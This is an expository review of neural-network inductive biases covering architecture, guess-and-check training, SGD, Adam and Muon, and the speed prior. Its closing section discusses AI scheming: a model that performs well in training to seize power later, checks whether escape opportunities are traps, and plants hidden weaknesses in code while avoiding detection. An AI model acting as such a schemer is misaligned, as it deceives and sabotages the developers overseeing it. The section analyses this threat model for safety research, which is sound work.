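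*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compares transformers with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain fully connected networks. The task is a version of parity in which only a hidden half of the d input bits counts. With four bits, the label might be the parity of the first and third, so 1100 gets the label 1. The network has to discover which bits matter, and with 16 bits there are 12,870 possible subsets of eight. In the noisy version, a set fraction of the labels is wrong.

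With noise-free labels and 8,000 examples, about an eighth of the possible inputs, both architectures reliably learned the 16-bit version. Low sensitivity can't explain the transformer's success, because a function that answered 1 on the memorised positive examples and 0 everywhere else would fit the same data with an average sensitivity of about 2, compared with 8 for the hidden parity. The transformer learned the parity, which is simple to describe, despite its much higher sensitivity.

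The architectures differed more when the amount of data or noise changed. With ten times as much data and the same 10,000 training steps, the MLP could learn parities on up to 22 bits, but the transformer got worse. These are the transformer's accuracies on 18 bits, where 50% is chance:

| Training examples | 10,000 steps: training / test (%) | Steps in proportion to data: training / test (%) |
|---|---|---|
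| 2,400 | 99.3 / 53.7 | 81.7 / 49.4 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 / 75.7 | 86.7 / 70.5 |
| 24,000 | 59.4 / 54.9 | 79.2 / 61.0 |
| 80,000 | 50.6 / 50.1 | 100 / 100 |

At 8,000 examples, both columns use 10,000 steps, so the differences in that row show roughly how much results vary between runs. At 80,000 examples, the transformer had barely begun to fit its training data after 10,000 steps, but it solved the task completely after 100,000. It was learning slowly, and a comparison at 10,000 steps would have made it look unable to generalise.

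With noisy labels, the transformer was less likely than the MLP to memorise wrong labels, but it lost more accuracy as the number of bits grew. The pattern was similar when Paren combined five short parities, each correct 60% of the time, with a longer one that was always correct. With fresh examples at every step, the MLP used the longer parity more successfully than it had with a fixed training set, while the transformer often did worse.

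We can't attribute all of these differences to architecture. The transformer had about 35 times as many parameters as the MLP, a lower learning rate, and regularisation that the MLP lacked. Paren chose the sizes so that the tasks would be neither trivial nor impossible for either model, and presents the results as a description of two model families rather than a controlled test of one component.

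### Training without gradients

If architecture explains most of the bias, networks should generalise even when something other than gradient descent selects the weights. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* describes an early test of this using VGG13, an image classifier, trained with 11 gradient-based methods and two others. All the resulting networks generalised far better than a linear model, though not equally well.

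Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, tested a method called guess-and-check, which draws complete sets of random weights until one classifies every training example correctly. This amounts to sampling from the prior over functions, restricted to functions that fit the data. Guess-and-check and other gradient-free methods reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's. The comparison covers only small training sets, because the chance of guessing a perfect fit shrinks rapidly as examples are added.

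The architecture did not guarantee good generalisation. Chiang and colleagues also used SGD with a "poisoned" loss that rewarded wrong answers on five test examples, and found networks that fitted all 11 training examples but got those five wrong. Such networks exist, but random sampling rarely finds them. Teney and colleagues report that the guess-and-check result holds under a different loss function but disappears when the MLP is replaced with a network designed to give every Fourier frequency equal weight. This suggests that the bias comes from how weights map to functions.

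Berchenko (2024), in *Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning*, proves a related result for random Boolean formulas, built as trees of AND and OR gates. Suppose the target needs L gates and depends on n input bits. A random tree computes it with a probability of at least about (8n)^(−L), so guess-and-check should succeed within about (8n)^L attempts. A function with accuracy below 1/2 + δ fits s random examples with a probability of at most (1/2 + δ)^s. The chance of accepting such a function before finding the target is therefore at most about

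(8n)^L × (1/2 + δ)^s,

which is tiny when s is large compared with L log n. Uniformly random construction doesn't choose uniformly among functions, since simple functions have many more constructions.

For a million black-and-white images of 784 pixels, this bound guarantees 90% accuracy only if the target needs fewer than about 12,000 gates. Berchenko's own estimate, about 350,000 gates, leaves out constant factors. The algorithm is also too slow to be practical, since a target with just 10 gates could take around 10³⁸ attempts. Berchenko accepts that gradient descent is needed to find a solution in reasonable time, but argues that it isn't what makes the solution simple.

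He extends the argument to infinitely wide neural networks, where he claims that guess-and-check and gradient descent give the same distribution of solutions. The two distributions match exactly if training adjusts only the output layer. If training adjusts every layer, gradient descent's solutions depend on the NTK, while guess-and-check's depend on the covariance of the random networks' outputs. The two methods then generally give different predictions between the training points.

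For finite networks, Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues (2024) that a disproportionately large part of a wide network's parameter space corresponds to functions that much narrower networks can compute. If one of those functions fits the data, random search is therefore likely to find it.

Increasing width can also make random search generalise worse. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* proves this for matrix factorisation, in which a model represents one matrix as a product of several, like the linear networks that learn one mode at a time. With enough width, gradient descent provably generalises better than random search. Increasing depth, however, improves random search. Teney and colleagues found that width left the complexity of random functions unchanged and that depth tended to raise it. Measured complexity is therefore an unreliable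 guide to how well random search will generalise.

### Changing only the training procedure

The strongest evidence for the training procedure's share comes from experiments that keep the architecture fixed. In May 2026, Das and colleagues trained the same nine-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 from initial weights at 25 scales. With SGD at a low learning rate and batches of 128, final test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, although every network fitted more than 99.5% of its training data. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 epochs barely changed the gap.

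Changing the procedure closed it. The gap fell to 0.3 points when the researchers raised the learning rate tenfold and added a strong L2 penalty, which pulls weights towards zero. With a standard tuned recipe, accuracy was 94.2% and the gap disappeared. (Adam and Muon left gaps of only 4 to 5 points even at the low learning rate.)

The two-weight network f(x) = abx shows how training can preserve or erase its starting point. Gradient flow conserves D = a² − b², but an L2 penalty of strength λ makes D decay as e^(−2λt). Finite, noisy SGD steps also erode D, but only at a rate that depends on the square of the learning rate η. Das and colleagues propose that the relevant measures of time are

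λ Ση for the L2 penalty, and (1/b) Ση² for SGD noise,

where b is the batch size and the sums run over all training steps. At a learning rate of 0.01 and a batch size of 128, a penalty that brought λ Ση to 0.94 left a gap of 17.4 points, while one that brought it to 4.7 reduced the gap to less than a point. After 5,000 epochs at the low learning rate, the SGD measure had reached only about 0.01, which fits the finding that longer training made no difference. The formulas come from simple linear models, so for residual networks they are a way to organise the results rather than a proven law.

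Das and colleagues conclude that the simplicity bias that matters in practice comes from regularisation during training, not from the random network's prior. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because the weight scale has a different role in their networks than in Mingard and colleagues' tanh networks. The residual networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's signals. Multiplying the weights before a normalisation layer by a constant leaves that layer's output almost unchanged, so the scale has little effect on which functions random networks compute, but it does affect training. Under SGD, weights 25 times as large initially change direction about 625 times as slowly. The 26.5-point gap is therefore good evidence that training dynamics can alter the final function, but closing the gap doesn't show that training has removed the architecture's inductive bias.

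The two sources of bias can also reinforce each other. *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (Mingard, 2025) analyses a simplified network whose functions correspond to logical formulas of AND clauses joined by OR. "Copy the first bit" needs one clause, three-bit majority needs three and three-bit parity needs four. The prior exponentially favours functions with short formulas. Weight decay strengthens that preference and substantially improves generalisation. Mingard also finds that in wide networks, SGD approximates Bayesian inference, which amounts to sampling from the prior restricted to functions that fit the training data. He links the breakdown of this approximation to feature learning.

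### Final functions and the order of learning

Much of this evidence concerns the function a network ends up with, and little concerns what it learns first. Guess-and-check has no order of learning, because it rejects every network that doesn't already fit the data. Mingard and colleagues recorded the function when training error reached zero, and Das and colleagues used the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. Paren's accuracies after a fixed number of steps do depend on learning speed, but they come from models that differ in more than architecture. Teney and colleagues distinguish their result from the spectral bias seen during training.

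The prior and the order of learning can still favor the same patterns. For a wide two-layer ReLU network with bias terms and inputs on a circle, symmetry means that both can be analyzed in terms of waves of different frequencies. In random networks, the average squared amplitude of frequency k falls roughly as 1/k⁴ at high frequencies. Under gradient descent on both layers, the time needed to learn that frequency grows as k². Low frequencies are therefore both stronger in random networks and learned sooner, but the two rates differ, so measuring one does not determine the other.

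Changing the optimiser can remove the order of learning without affecting the final function. In the kernel regime, the residual r under ordinary gradient descent follows dr/dt = −Kr, where K is now the NTK, and the slow waves are learned first. If an optimiser instead multiplies the residual by the inverse of K before computing each parameter update, the equation becomes dr/dt = −r and every mode is learned at the same rate. Both methods move the parameters only along combinations of the same example gradients, and only one such combination fits the data exactly. Starting from the same weights, they therefore reach the same final function, including its predictions between the training points.

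## Choosing an optimiser: how SGD, Adam and Muon change the order

When a network's features change during training, the choice of optimiser can affect the final function as well as the order of learning. SGD, Adam and Muon start from the same gradient and differ mainly in how much information about the gradient's size they discard.

### What each update rule discards

Let W be one weight matrix and G the gradient of the loss with respect to it, estimated from a batch of examples. SGD makes the update

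W ← W − ηG,

where η is the learning rate. This keeps all the information about size, so a weight with ten times the gradient moves ten times as far. In practice, people often add momentum, which replaces G with a running sum of recent gradients.

Adam keeps two running averages for every weight: M, the average gradient, and V, the average squared gradient. Its update is

W ← W − η M/√V,

with the division done separately for each weight. (A small constant prevents division by zero.) If a weight's gradient stays steady, M/√V is close to 1 or −1, however large or small the gradient is. If the gradient keeps changing sign, M is small and the weight hardly moves. Adam therefore discards the typical size of each weight's gradient but keeps its sign and its consistency. When both averages contain only the latest gradient, Adam becomes sign descent, which moves every weight by exactly η. Theorists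 often analyse sign descent as a stand-in for Adam.

Muon first adds momentum and then takes the singular value decomposition of the result, PSQᵀ. The matrices P and Q hold the output and input directions of the update, and the diagonal matrix S holds its singular values. Muon drops S:

W ← W − η PQᵀ.

The weights then move by the same amount along every direction present in the gradient. Muon approximates PQᵀ with a few matrix multiplications, because an exact decomposition at every step would be too slow. Spectral descent, the version that theorists study, uses the exact decomposition and no momentum.

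Adam and Muon both normalise the gradient, but their updates can be very different. Suppose the gradient has rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). Its singular values are 4, for the direction in which both inputs rise together, and 2, for the direction in which one rises and the other falls. SGD moves the two directions in the ratio 2:1. Muon's update is the identity matrix, which moves them equally. The update from sign descent, a simplified form of Adam, is a matrix of ones with singular values 2 and 0, so it moves only the stronger direction. If the gradient were diagonal, with entries 4 and 2, sign descent and Muon would give the same update. Adam's effect on a direction therefore depends on how that direction lines up with individual weights, and Dragutinović and colleagues note that this makes Adam's order of learning hard to derive.

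### The order under spectral descent

For Muon's simplified form, the two-layer linear network gives an exact answer. With whitened inputs and aligned, balanced weights, each mode has one weight in each layer, and both equal √θ, where θ is the mode's strength in the network. If λ is its strength in the data, the gradient for each of these weights has size √θ(λ − θ). Gradient flow moves the weights at that speed, so strong modes get ahead. Spectral descent keeps only the sign, so every weight grows at the same constant speed until its mode reaches λ. Since θ is the square of the weight, rescaling time to remove a factor of 2 gives

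dθ/dt = √θ · sign(λ − θ).

Starting from θ₀, the solution is

θ(t) = (√θ₀ + t/2)² until θ reaches λ.

A mode's growth doesn't depend on its final strength λ, so all unfinished modes have the same strength at any moment, and the mode with the smallest λ finishes first. A mode reaches half its final strength at t = 2(√(λ/2) − √θ₀). With θ₀ = 0.001, three modes with final strengths of 2, 1 and 0.2 all have a strength of 0.1 at t = 0.57. This is half the final strength of the weakest mode, but 5% of the final strength of the strongest.

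| λ | Gradient flow: time to 50% | Spectral descent: time to 50% | Spectral descent with strong small-batch noise: time to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 6.9 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 0.2 | 26.5 | 0.6 | 3.6 |

The columns use different units of time, so they don't show which method is faster. Only the order and the ratios within a column are meaningful.

Under spectral descent, the mode with the smallest final weight finishes first, so weak patterns are not always learned first. Dragutinović and colleagues also analyse a simplified attention layer, trained to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. Each head handles one direction of the input, and for long inputs its final weight is inversely proportional to λ, which is now the variance in that direction. Under spectral descent, all the heads grow together and the learning time is proportional to λ^(−1/3), so the high-variance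 directions finish first. Halving the variance lengthens the learning time by only 26%. Under gradient flow, the length of the plateau before a head starts to grow is proportional to 1/λ², so halving the variance makes the plateau four times as long.

Because spectral descent discards the size of the gradient, it overshoots near the end of training. When a mode has almost reached its target, its gradient is tiny, but spectral descent still takes a full-sized step. Dragutinović and colleagues saw the learned strengths oscillate around their targets in simulations, and adding momentum didn't stop the oscillation.

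### How small batches restore the order

The calculation above assumes that every step uses the whole data set, but Jacobs and Burkholz show that noise from small batches can reverse its conclusion.

Suppose a mode's true error is λ − θ, and the batch adds random noise with standard deviation s. The sign of the sum is sometimes wrong, and the average step is

erf((λ − θ) / (s√2)),

where erf is the error function, which rises smoothly from −1 to 1. If the error is much larger than the noise, the sign is nearly always right and the average step is close to 1, as before. If the error is a tenth of s, the average step is about 0.08, and if it is a hundredth of s, about 0.008. Noise thus makes the average step proportional to the error again. It doesn't change the average step of gradient descent, which was already proportional to the gradient.

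Jacobs and Burkholz assume that the variance of the noise is proportional to the loss. When the noise is strong, the average dynamics become

dθ/dt = √θ(λ − θ),

and the time to half strength is

t = (2/√λ) × (artanh √(1/2) − artanh √(θ₀/λ)).

This formula gives the last column of the table, where the strongest mode is again learned first. The times in that column are rescaled, and each training step covers more rescaled time as the loss falls. The modes are therefore learned in the same order in real training, but the ratios between their learning times are different.

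The restored order separates the modes less than gradient flow does. When the mode with λ = 2 reaches 90% of its final strength, the other two have already reached 74% and 32%. Under gradient flow, they would have reached only 12% and 1%. Adding layers increases the separation. With L layers, the growth factor √θ becomes θ^(1−1/L), which approaches the θ of two-layer gradient flow as L grows.

To check the theory, Jacobs and Burkholz trained a two-layer linear network to reproduce a 10 × 10 matrix of rank five. With all 2,000 examples in each batch, Muon without momentum learned the five modes in parallel. With one example per batch, it learned them in sequence, with longer delays than the equation predicts. They suspect the delays are longer because real batch noise is concentrated in a few directions, whereas their model spreads it evenly. The sequence also appeared with momentum and at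 several learning rates.

Noise can also change the final function. Another experiment trained a 20-layer diagonal linear network, in which spectral descent and sign descent are the same. The target depended on only 5 of 100 inputs, and with 40 training examples, many solutions fitted perfectly. With full batches, the network reached a low training loss but spread its weights over many irrelevant inputs. With one example per batch, it recovered the correct five. Adding artificial noise to the full-batch gradient also worked, which is good evidence that the noise is responsible. With two layers, noise brought the solution closer to the target, but not all the way.

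### Adam, SGD and misleading cues

The best evidence on Adam concerns which features a network ends up using. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares Adam and gradient descent on a problem with three clusters of points in a plane. One class is a single cluster on the left, and the other is two clusters on the right, one above the other. A vertical line separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary bends around the left-hand cluster and uses both coordinates.

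The proof covers a two-layer ReLU network in the limit of infinite data, and assumes a simplified loss, fixed output weights and suitably spaced clusters. Under gradient flow, the weight vector of every hidden unit ends up pointing left or right, so the boundary is a straight line that depends only on the horizontal coordinate. Under sign descent, the weight vectors of the units whose outputs count towards the right-hand class end up pointing diagonally, some upwards and some downwards, and the boundary bends.

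The difference comes from how each method uses the size of the gradient. For a unit whose output favours the right-hand class, the vertical contributions from the upper and lower clusters partly cancel, leaving a large horizontal gradient and a small vertical one. Gradient flow therefore moves the unit's weights mostly horizontally, while sign descent moves them equally far in both directions. A separate proof shows that Adam with long running averages also learns a boundary that bends more than gradient descent's when the clusters shrink to points.

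The effect on accuracy in this problem is small. With 5,000 training points and an ordinary classification loss, Adam's test accuracy was 0.32 percentage points higher. The gap grew to about 0.6 points when the clusters were closer together.

The gap was much larger in data sets with a simple cue that fails at test time:

- In a digit task, images of 0 had a red patch in the corner, while images of 1 and 2 had a green one. The test images had the colours swapped.
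- In a paired-image task, the top half showed a 0 or a 1 and the bottom half showed a car or a truck. The vehicle determined the label, and the digit was 95% correlated with it. The score is the accuracy on the worst of four groups, defined by the combination of digit and vehicle.
- In a task with 50 bits, the label depended on eight of them through a complicated rule, and a single other bit had a correlation of 0.9 with the label.

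| Measure (%) | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Digits with swapped colours: accuracy | 66.6 | 86 |
| Paired images: worst-group accuracy | 0.8 | 14.2 |
| Paired images: worst-group accuracy after refitting the last layer | 71.0 | 84.7 |
| Bits: test accuracy | 89.6 | 97.9 |

The network trained with SGD also behaved more like a linear model. On the digit task, its predictions matched a linear model's on 95.5% of test images, compared with 84% for the network trained with Adam. Adam also gave better worst-group accuracy than SGD on four standard benchmarks, two of photographs and two of text.

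The Adam network's worst-group accuracy of 14.2% is far below chance on a two-way choice, so it still relied mainly on the simple cue, the digit. Refitting the last layer on balanced data raised even the SGD network's accuracy to 71%, which means its internal features already contained much of the information about the vehicle. Networks trained with different optimisers differed both in what they represented and in how much their outputs used it. Because the experiments compare networks late in training, they give little evidence about which feature each network learned first.

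### When the dominant feature is the right one

Vasudeva and colleagues caution that richer features aren't always better. Dragutinović and colleagues tested a case where they could help or hurt. They added one bright pixel to each image of a handwritten digit, at a position that revealed the label, so a network could classify the training images from the digit, the pixel or both. They trained a small convolutional network with batches of 64, then tested it on images without the pixel and on images where the pixel was in the position for the wrong digit.

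With SGD, the network relied on the digit alone for longer, and its final answers followed the digit more often than the pixel when the two disagreed. This was still true when training was extended to 100 epochs. With Muon, the network began to use the pixel earlier, and its final answers followed the pixel more often. A linear classifier fitted to the last hidden layer could recover both features throughout training with either optimiser. The networks therefore represented both features but differed in how strongly they relied on each.

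When the pixel was dim, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon on images without the pixel. As the pixel became brighter, Muon overtook SGD. The researchers explain this with the linear theory, in which SGD concentrates on the dominant feature (the digit when the pixel is dim, the pixel when it is bright), whereas Muon learns both at once. The same crossover appeared when only 90% or 95% of the training images contained the pixel, but in that case accuracy was measured on images with a misleading pixel.

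This also helps reconcile the results for Adam. Dragutinović and colleagues found that Adam, like Muon, could do worse than SGD in the pixel task. The cues in the earlier tests, such as a coloured patch or half an image, were probably strong enough to dominate, so SGD's preference for the dominant feature was harmful there. However, nobody has measured the strength of these features independently of what the networks learned. The brightness experiment changes one feature's strength directly but doesn't give a threshold for new data sets.

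### When many tasks share one structure

Learning the strongest mode first can also help a network learn that several tasks are the same. Dragutinović and colleagues tested this with a routing task, a toy version of a model that handles several kinds of data. The task had seven sources of input, each encoding the numbers 1 to 4 differently, and seven kinds of output. The network had to map each number to a fixed vector. Each source had its own linear encoder and each output its own linear decoder, but all shared one hidden layer of 64 × 64 weights.

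Training covered only 14 of the 49 possible source-output pairs. The network trained with SGD also answered the other 35 correctly. The one trained with spectral descent learned the 14 training pairs just as accurately but failed on most of the others. The hidden layer had a rank of about four, the minimum for the task, when trained with SGD, and a much higher effective rank (roughly, the number of directions a matrix uses substantially) when trained with spectral descent.

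A direction in the hidden layer that serves many pairs receives gradient from all of them, so under SGD it grows faster than a direction that serves only one pair. It then solves the task before the separate solutions develop. Spectral descent removes this advantage by moving all the directions equally, so which solution the network learns depends on other factors, such as the random initial weights.

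A small transformer gave a similar result. It learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. When trained with SGD, but not with Muon, Adam or AdamW (Adam with weight decay), it also learned to count in steps of −2, which it had never seen. But SGD also failed when the researchers switched to cross-entropy loss, added layer normalisation, added the usual fully connected layers or reduced the rank of the attention heads. Most language models use the first three of these, so the experiment doesn't show that SGD would help a language model find shared rules.

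Both experiments already used batches, and this did not solve the problem for spectral descent. In the routing task, each batch contained 14 of the 56 distinct examples, one from each training pair, so the batch noise may have been too weak to restore the order. No experiment has tested whether noisier batches would make spectral descent generalise here.

### Batch size in vision and language models

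Jacobs and Burkholz tested the effect of batch size in more realistic networks trained with Muon. They trained an image transformer on ImageNet, a data set of about a million labelled photographs, with batches of 256 to 6,144 images. Smaller batches led to a lower effective rank at every learning rate. In the matrices that determine where the model attends, effective rank rose by about 42% from the smallest batch to the largest. Larger batches also tended to reduce accuracy.

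The effect was much weaker in language. The researchers trained a model with 162 million parameters on 3.2 billion tokens of text.

| Sequences per batch | Total effective rank, fixed learning rate | Total effective rank, learning rate scaled with batch | Accuracy (%), fixed / scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 42,928 | 42,928 | 40.79 / 40.79 |
| 512 | 43,040 | 42,952 | 40.48 / 40.71 |
| 1,024 | 43,182 | 43,048 | 40.18 / 40.78 |

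Quadrupling the batch size raised the effective rank by 0.6% at a fixed learning rate and by 0.3% when the learning rate increased with the batch size. Both increases are larger than the variation between runs but still tiny, and accuracy hardly changed in the second case.

Effective rank at the end of training is also only indirect evidence about the order of learning. Because the amount of text was fixed, the model trained with the smallest batch took four times as many steps as the one trained with the largest, and this alone could affect the rank. A direct test would follow individual features throughout training at different batch sizes, as the matrix experiment did.

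### Patterns that rarely occur

Most words in a language are rare, but together they make up a large part of any text. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) found in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* that gradient descent reduces the loss on rare words more slowly than the loss on common ones. Adam and sign-based methods are less sensitive to how often a word occurs. The same pattern appeared in language transformers, image classifiers and linear models when a few classes were common and many were rare, which suggests that the imbalance causes it, not something specific to language or transformers. They also proved that for a linear model in continuous time, gradient descent converges slowly on rare classes and sign descent does not.

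The two-layer linear network shows the same contrast. Under gradient flow, a pattern's learning time is inversely proportional to its occurrence rate p. Full-batch spectral descent uses only the sign of p(w − θ), where w is the response strength the pattern needs. This sign doesn't depend on p, so patterns that need equally strong responses are learned at the same time, however rare they are.

Batches bring back part of the difference. Consider spectral descent on a single weight matrix that links each input pattern to its own output, where the patterns don't overlap. A pattern that appears in the batch gets a full-sized update, however many times it appears, and one that is absent gets none. The average learning speed is therefore proportional to the chance that a batch of B examples contains the pattern, 1 − (1 − p)^B. Compare a pattern that makes up 10% of examples with one that makes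 up 0.1%:

| Method | How many times faster the common pattern is learned |
|---|---|
| SGD, any batch size | 100 |
| Spectral descent, B = 64 | about 16 |
| Spectral descent, B = 1,024 | about 1.6 |

In this idealised case, small batches help restore an SGD-like order, which disadvantages rare patterns. Muon's momentum should weaken this effect, because a pattern still contributes to the running sum of gradients for some steps after it appears.

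*Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025), by Shuche Wang and colleagues, studies this kind of memory in language models, where weight matrices store links such as that between a person and their birthplace. Dragutinović and colleagues report that Muon outperformed Adam in that paper's tests on questions about biographies, some of which appeared much more often than others. The benefit was greatest in the fully connected layers and in the attention matrices that determine what information a head passes on. The usual explanation, as Huang (2026) summarises it in *Muon as a Residual Connection*, is that equalising the singular values stops dominant directions from overwhelming weaker but important ones.

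Learning rare facts sooner and failing to find shared structure may have the same cause. A rare fact and an unnecessary separate solution both produce weak directions in the gradient, and Muon strengthens both. Equalising the directions helps when the weak ones contain information that the network needs and can't get from the strong ones.

### What happens to frequency bias

Neither Adam nor Muon is designed to remove frequency bias. Adam rescales the update to each weight, and Muon equalises the update across directions within each weight matrix, whereas the modes that determine frequency bias in the kernel regime involve all the weights together. Frequency bias persisted in the networks that Rahaman et al. and Xu et al. trained with Adam.

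Methods that use the interactions between weights can remove it. Jiang, Voronin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent*, study the Levenberg–Marquardt method, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse of μI + JᵀJ. The matrix J holds the gradients of the network's outputs with respect to its weights, and μ is a positive constant. In the kernel regime, a mode whose NTK eigenvalue is κ then decays at the rate

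κ / (μ + κ)

instead of κ. For the two-layer network on a circle, setting μ to the eigenvalue for frequency 10 cuts the ratio between the learning speeds of frequencies 1 and 10 from about 217 to about 2. As μ approaches zero, the method becomes Gauss–Newton, which learns all the modes at the same rate, except those with eigenvalues too small for the computer to invert reliably. Those are usually the highest frequencies.

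In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, both methods learned all frequencies faster than SGD and Adam. They also tested Levenberg–Marquardt on handwritten digits with enlarged initial weights, which make networks fit the training data long before they generalise. Levenberg–Marquardt shortened this delay but ended with lower test accuracy than Adam or AdamW. Switching to a first-order method (one that uses only the gradient) after the early phase restored the accuracy. Learning all frequencies at the same rate helps when fine detail matters, as in many physics problems, but the matrix calculations require a lot of compute, and the theory covers only the kernel regime.

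### Which optimiser to choose

SGD is worth trying when the strongest pattern in the data is likely to be the right one, or when several tasks should share a solution. However, it is slow to leave saddle points, and Dragutinović and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to train large models reliably with it. Adam suits data with many rare classes, and it can reduce reliance on a dominant cue that won't hold later. The case for Muon is strongest when a model must store many rare facts. If low-rank solutions matter too, smaller batches may help, although the gain in the language model was slight.

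Huang notes that developers chose Muon for large language models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V4 largely because it speeds up training, so its popularity isn't evidence that learning features in parallel is good in itself. Jacobs and Burkholz also cite work from 2026 in which updates with random or even inverted singular values performed about as well as Muon's, so Muon's success may not depend on making the singular values equal.

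Of these effects on learning order, the slower learning of rare words under gradient descent has the best support, because it appeared in language transformers as well as in proofs. The exact orders in which modes are learned come from linear networks, and the proofs that Adam learns richer features are for data that form clusters in a plane. Vasudeva and colleagues' tests on standard benchmarks are more realistic but measure final accuracy rather than learning order. The pixel, routing and counting experiments used networks small enough to train in minutes on a single GPU, and no one has shown that their results hold for large language models.

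## What speed bias is, and its place in arguments about scheming

Speed bias is a preference for functions that take few steps to run. Theoretical computer science gives it an exact form, in which a program's length is traded off against its running time. AI safety researchers became interested in it because a scheming model, which hides its aims, has more to work out than one that simply does its task, so a training process that favours short computations might select against scheming.

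### Scoring a program by its length and running time

Leonid Levin's score for a program p, with a length of |p| bits and a running time of t steps, is

|p| + log₂ t,

and lower is better. Each extra bit of length costs as much as a doubling of the running time. A 100-bit program that takes 2²⁰ steps, about a million, scores 120. A 115-bit program that takes 2⁴ steps, only 16, scores 119, so it wins although it is longer.

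*Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) turns these scores into a prior by giving each program a weight of 2^(−score), which equals 2^(−|p|)/t. If only length counted, the 100-bit program would have 2¹⁵ (32,768) times the weight of the 115-bit program. With running time included, the 115-bit program has twice the weight of the 100-bit program.

The original speed prior ranks these two programs in the opposite order. Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, proposed it as an alternative to Ray Solomonoff's universal prior, which weights programs by length alone and so gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. Schmidhuber's prior is based on a search that runs in phases, where phase i runs every program p of at most i bits for 2^(i−|p|) steps. The 100-bit program gets only half the steps it needs in phase 119 and finishes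 in phase 120, while the 115-bit program finishes in phase 119, so each finishes in the phase that matches its Levin score. But the prior then discounts every program by its length a second time, which makes the weight roughly 2^(−2|p|)/t. The scores become 220 and 234, so the prior favors the shorter, slower program.

Both priors still penalise slowness in the sense that Schmidhuber intended. His postulate, stated in *The New AI* (2003), is that everything that no method can compute within t steps must have a total probability at most inversely proportional to t. In Filan and colleagues' version, all outputs that need more than a million steps share at most a millionth of the probability. They also prove that, on any sequence that some program generates efficiently, the number of errors made by a predictor based on this prior grows only logarithmically with the sequence's length. However,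 no algorithm can compute the prior in polynomial time, so it is a theoretical ideal, not a way to train a model.

### Running time, circuit size and circuit depth

Running time is the number of steps a machine executes on an input. A circuit is a fixed arrangement of logic gates with no loops. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output.

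Computing the parity of 32 bits shows why the measures differ. Suppose each gate computes whether two bits differ. A chain that brings in one new bit at a time uses 31 gates and has a depth of 31. A tree that compares the bits in pairs, then compares the results in pairs, and so on, also uses 31 gates but has a depth of 5. A machine that executes one gate at a time needs 31 steps for either circuit, but hardware that executes many gates at once finishes the tree much sooner than the chain.

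| Measure | What it counts | In a network with a fixed number of layers |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | Steps executed on an input | The same for every function the network can learn |
| Circuit size | All gates | Total is fixed, but the number of units in substantial use can vary |
| Circuit depth | Gates on the longest path | Total is fixed, but the number of layers in substantial use can vary |

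In a network that does a fixed amount of computation, only a bias towards small size or depth could favour one function over another, and it would have to apply to the parts of the network that a function needs. Effective depth, the number of layers a network makes substantial use of, is therefore a natural thing to measure. Running time matters again when a model can vary its own computation, for example by writing more or less intermediate text before it answers.

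The effect of a speed bias depends on whether it limits a model's maximum computation time or penalizes its average. Colognese (2022), in *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!*, points out that a limit on the maximum leaves spare time on easy inputs. If hard inputs need 100 steps and easy ones need 20, a model limited to 100 steps can use the other 80 for something else on easy inputs. A penalty on the average discourages this.

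Hubinger (2022), in *Musings on the Speed Prior*, counts all these measures, including circuit size, as forms of speed prior. A prior based on running time also needs a length term, because running time alone isn't enough to define a probability distribution over programs, and one must then choose how to balance the two. Circuit size avoids this choice because the number of gates is itself a kind of description length. For the same reason, a commenter on the post objected that circuit size measures simplicity more than speed.

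### Why speed might count against scheming

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) defines a schemer as a model that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power for itself or other AIs later. He estimates about a 25% chance that developers would produce a schemer if they used standard methods and varied real-world tasks to train a model that is goal-directed, aware of its own situation and somewhat better than humans.

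A schemer has to do reasoning that other models can skip. Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds. It has to work out that doing well in training serves its long-term goal. It has to check whether an apparent chance to escape or take over is real or a trap set by its developers. It may also try to undermine its developers while still under their control, for example by putting hidden weaknesses into code, and then it has to avoid getting caught. This third kind is optional, because a schemer could behave well until an opportunity arises.

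If none of this reasoning helps with the task, it seems that removing it should leave a faster program that performs just as well. Christiano (2018) asked in *Open question* whether the smallest circuit for a task is always free of "daemons", optimisers inside the solution that pursue their own aims. This is hard to prove because a daemon's computation might be so entangled with the useful part that no efficient procedure could remove it and leave a smaller working circuit.

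A bias toward simplicity, by contrast, may favor schemers. Performing well in training is useful for almost any long-term goal, so a schemer's goal could be nearly anything, including something very simple. A non-schemer's goal has to match what the training rewards much more closely, so fewer simple goals are possible.

Carlsmith questions whether this argument predicts the right goals. Suppose "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal a model could have. If simplicity decided the outcome, a model trained only to collect gold coins should end up trying to maximise hydrogen, even though hydrogen never came up in training. He is sceptical of such predictions, partly because he doubts that the path of training can be ignored. He also notes that extra reasoning may need extra parameters, which would make a schemer more complex in one respect even if its goal were simpler.

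### Lost reward or a separate preference

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways that extra reasoning could count against a schemer. The first is through reward. A model that uses part of its computation for scheming has less left for the task, so it may perform slightly worse, and training will then select against it. This requires only a task on which more computation would help, not a preference for speed itself. The second is a bias toward faster models that acts in addition to reward, and would favor the faster of two models even if both performed equally well.

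Only the separate preference for shorter computations is an inductive bias. An experiment could establish the first way by showing that the extra reasoning lowers performance, but establishing the preference requires showing that training favours shorter computations when performance is equal.

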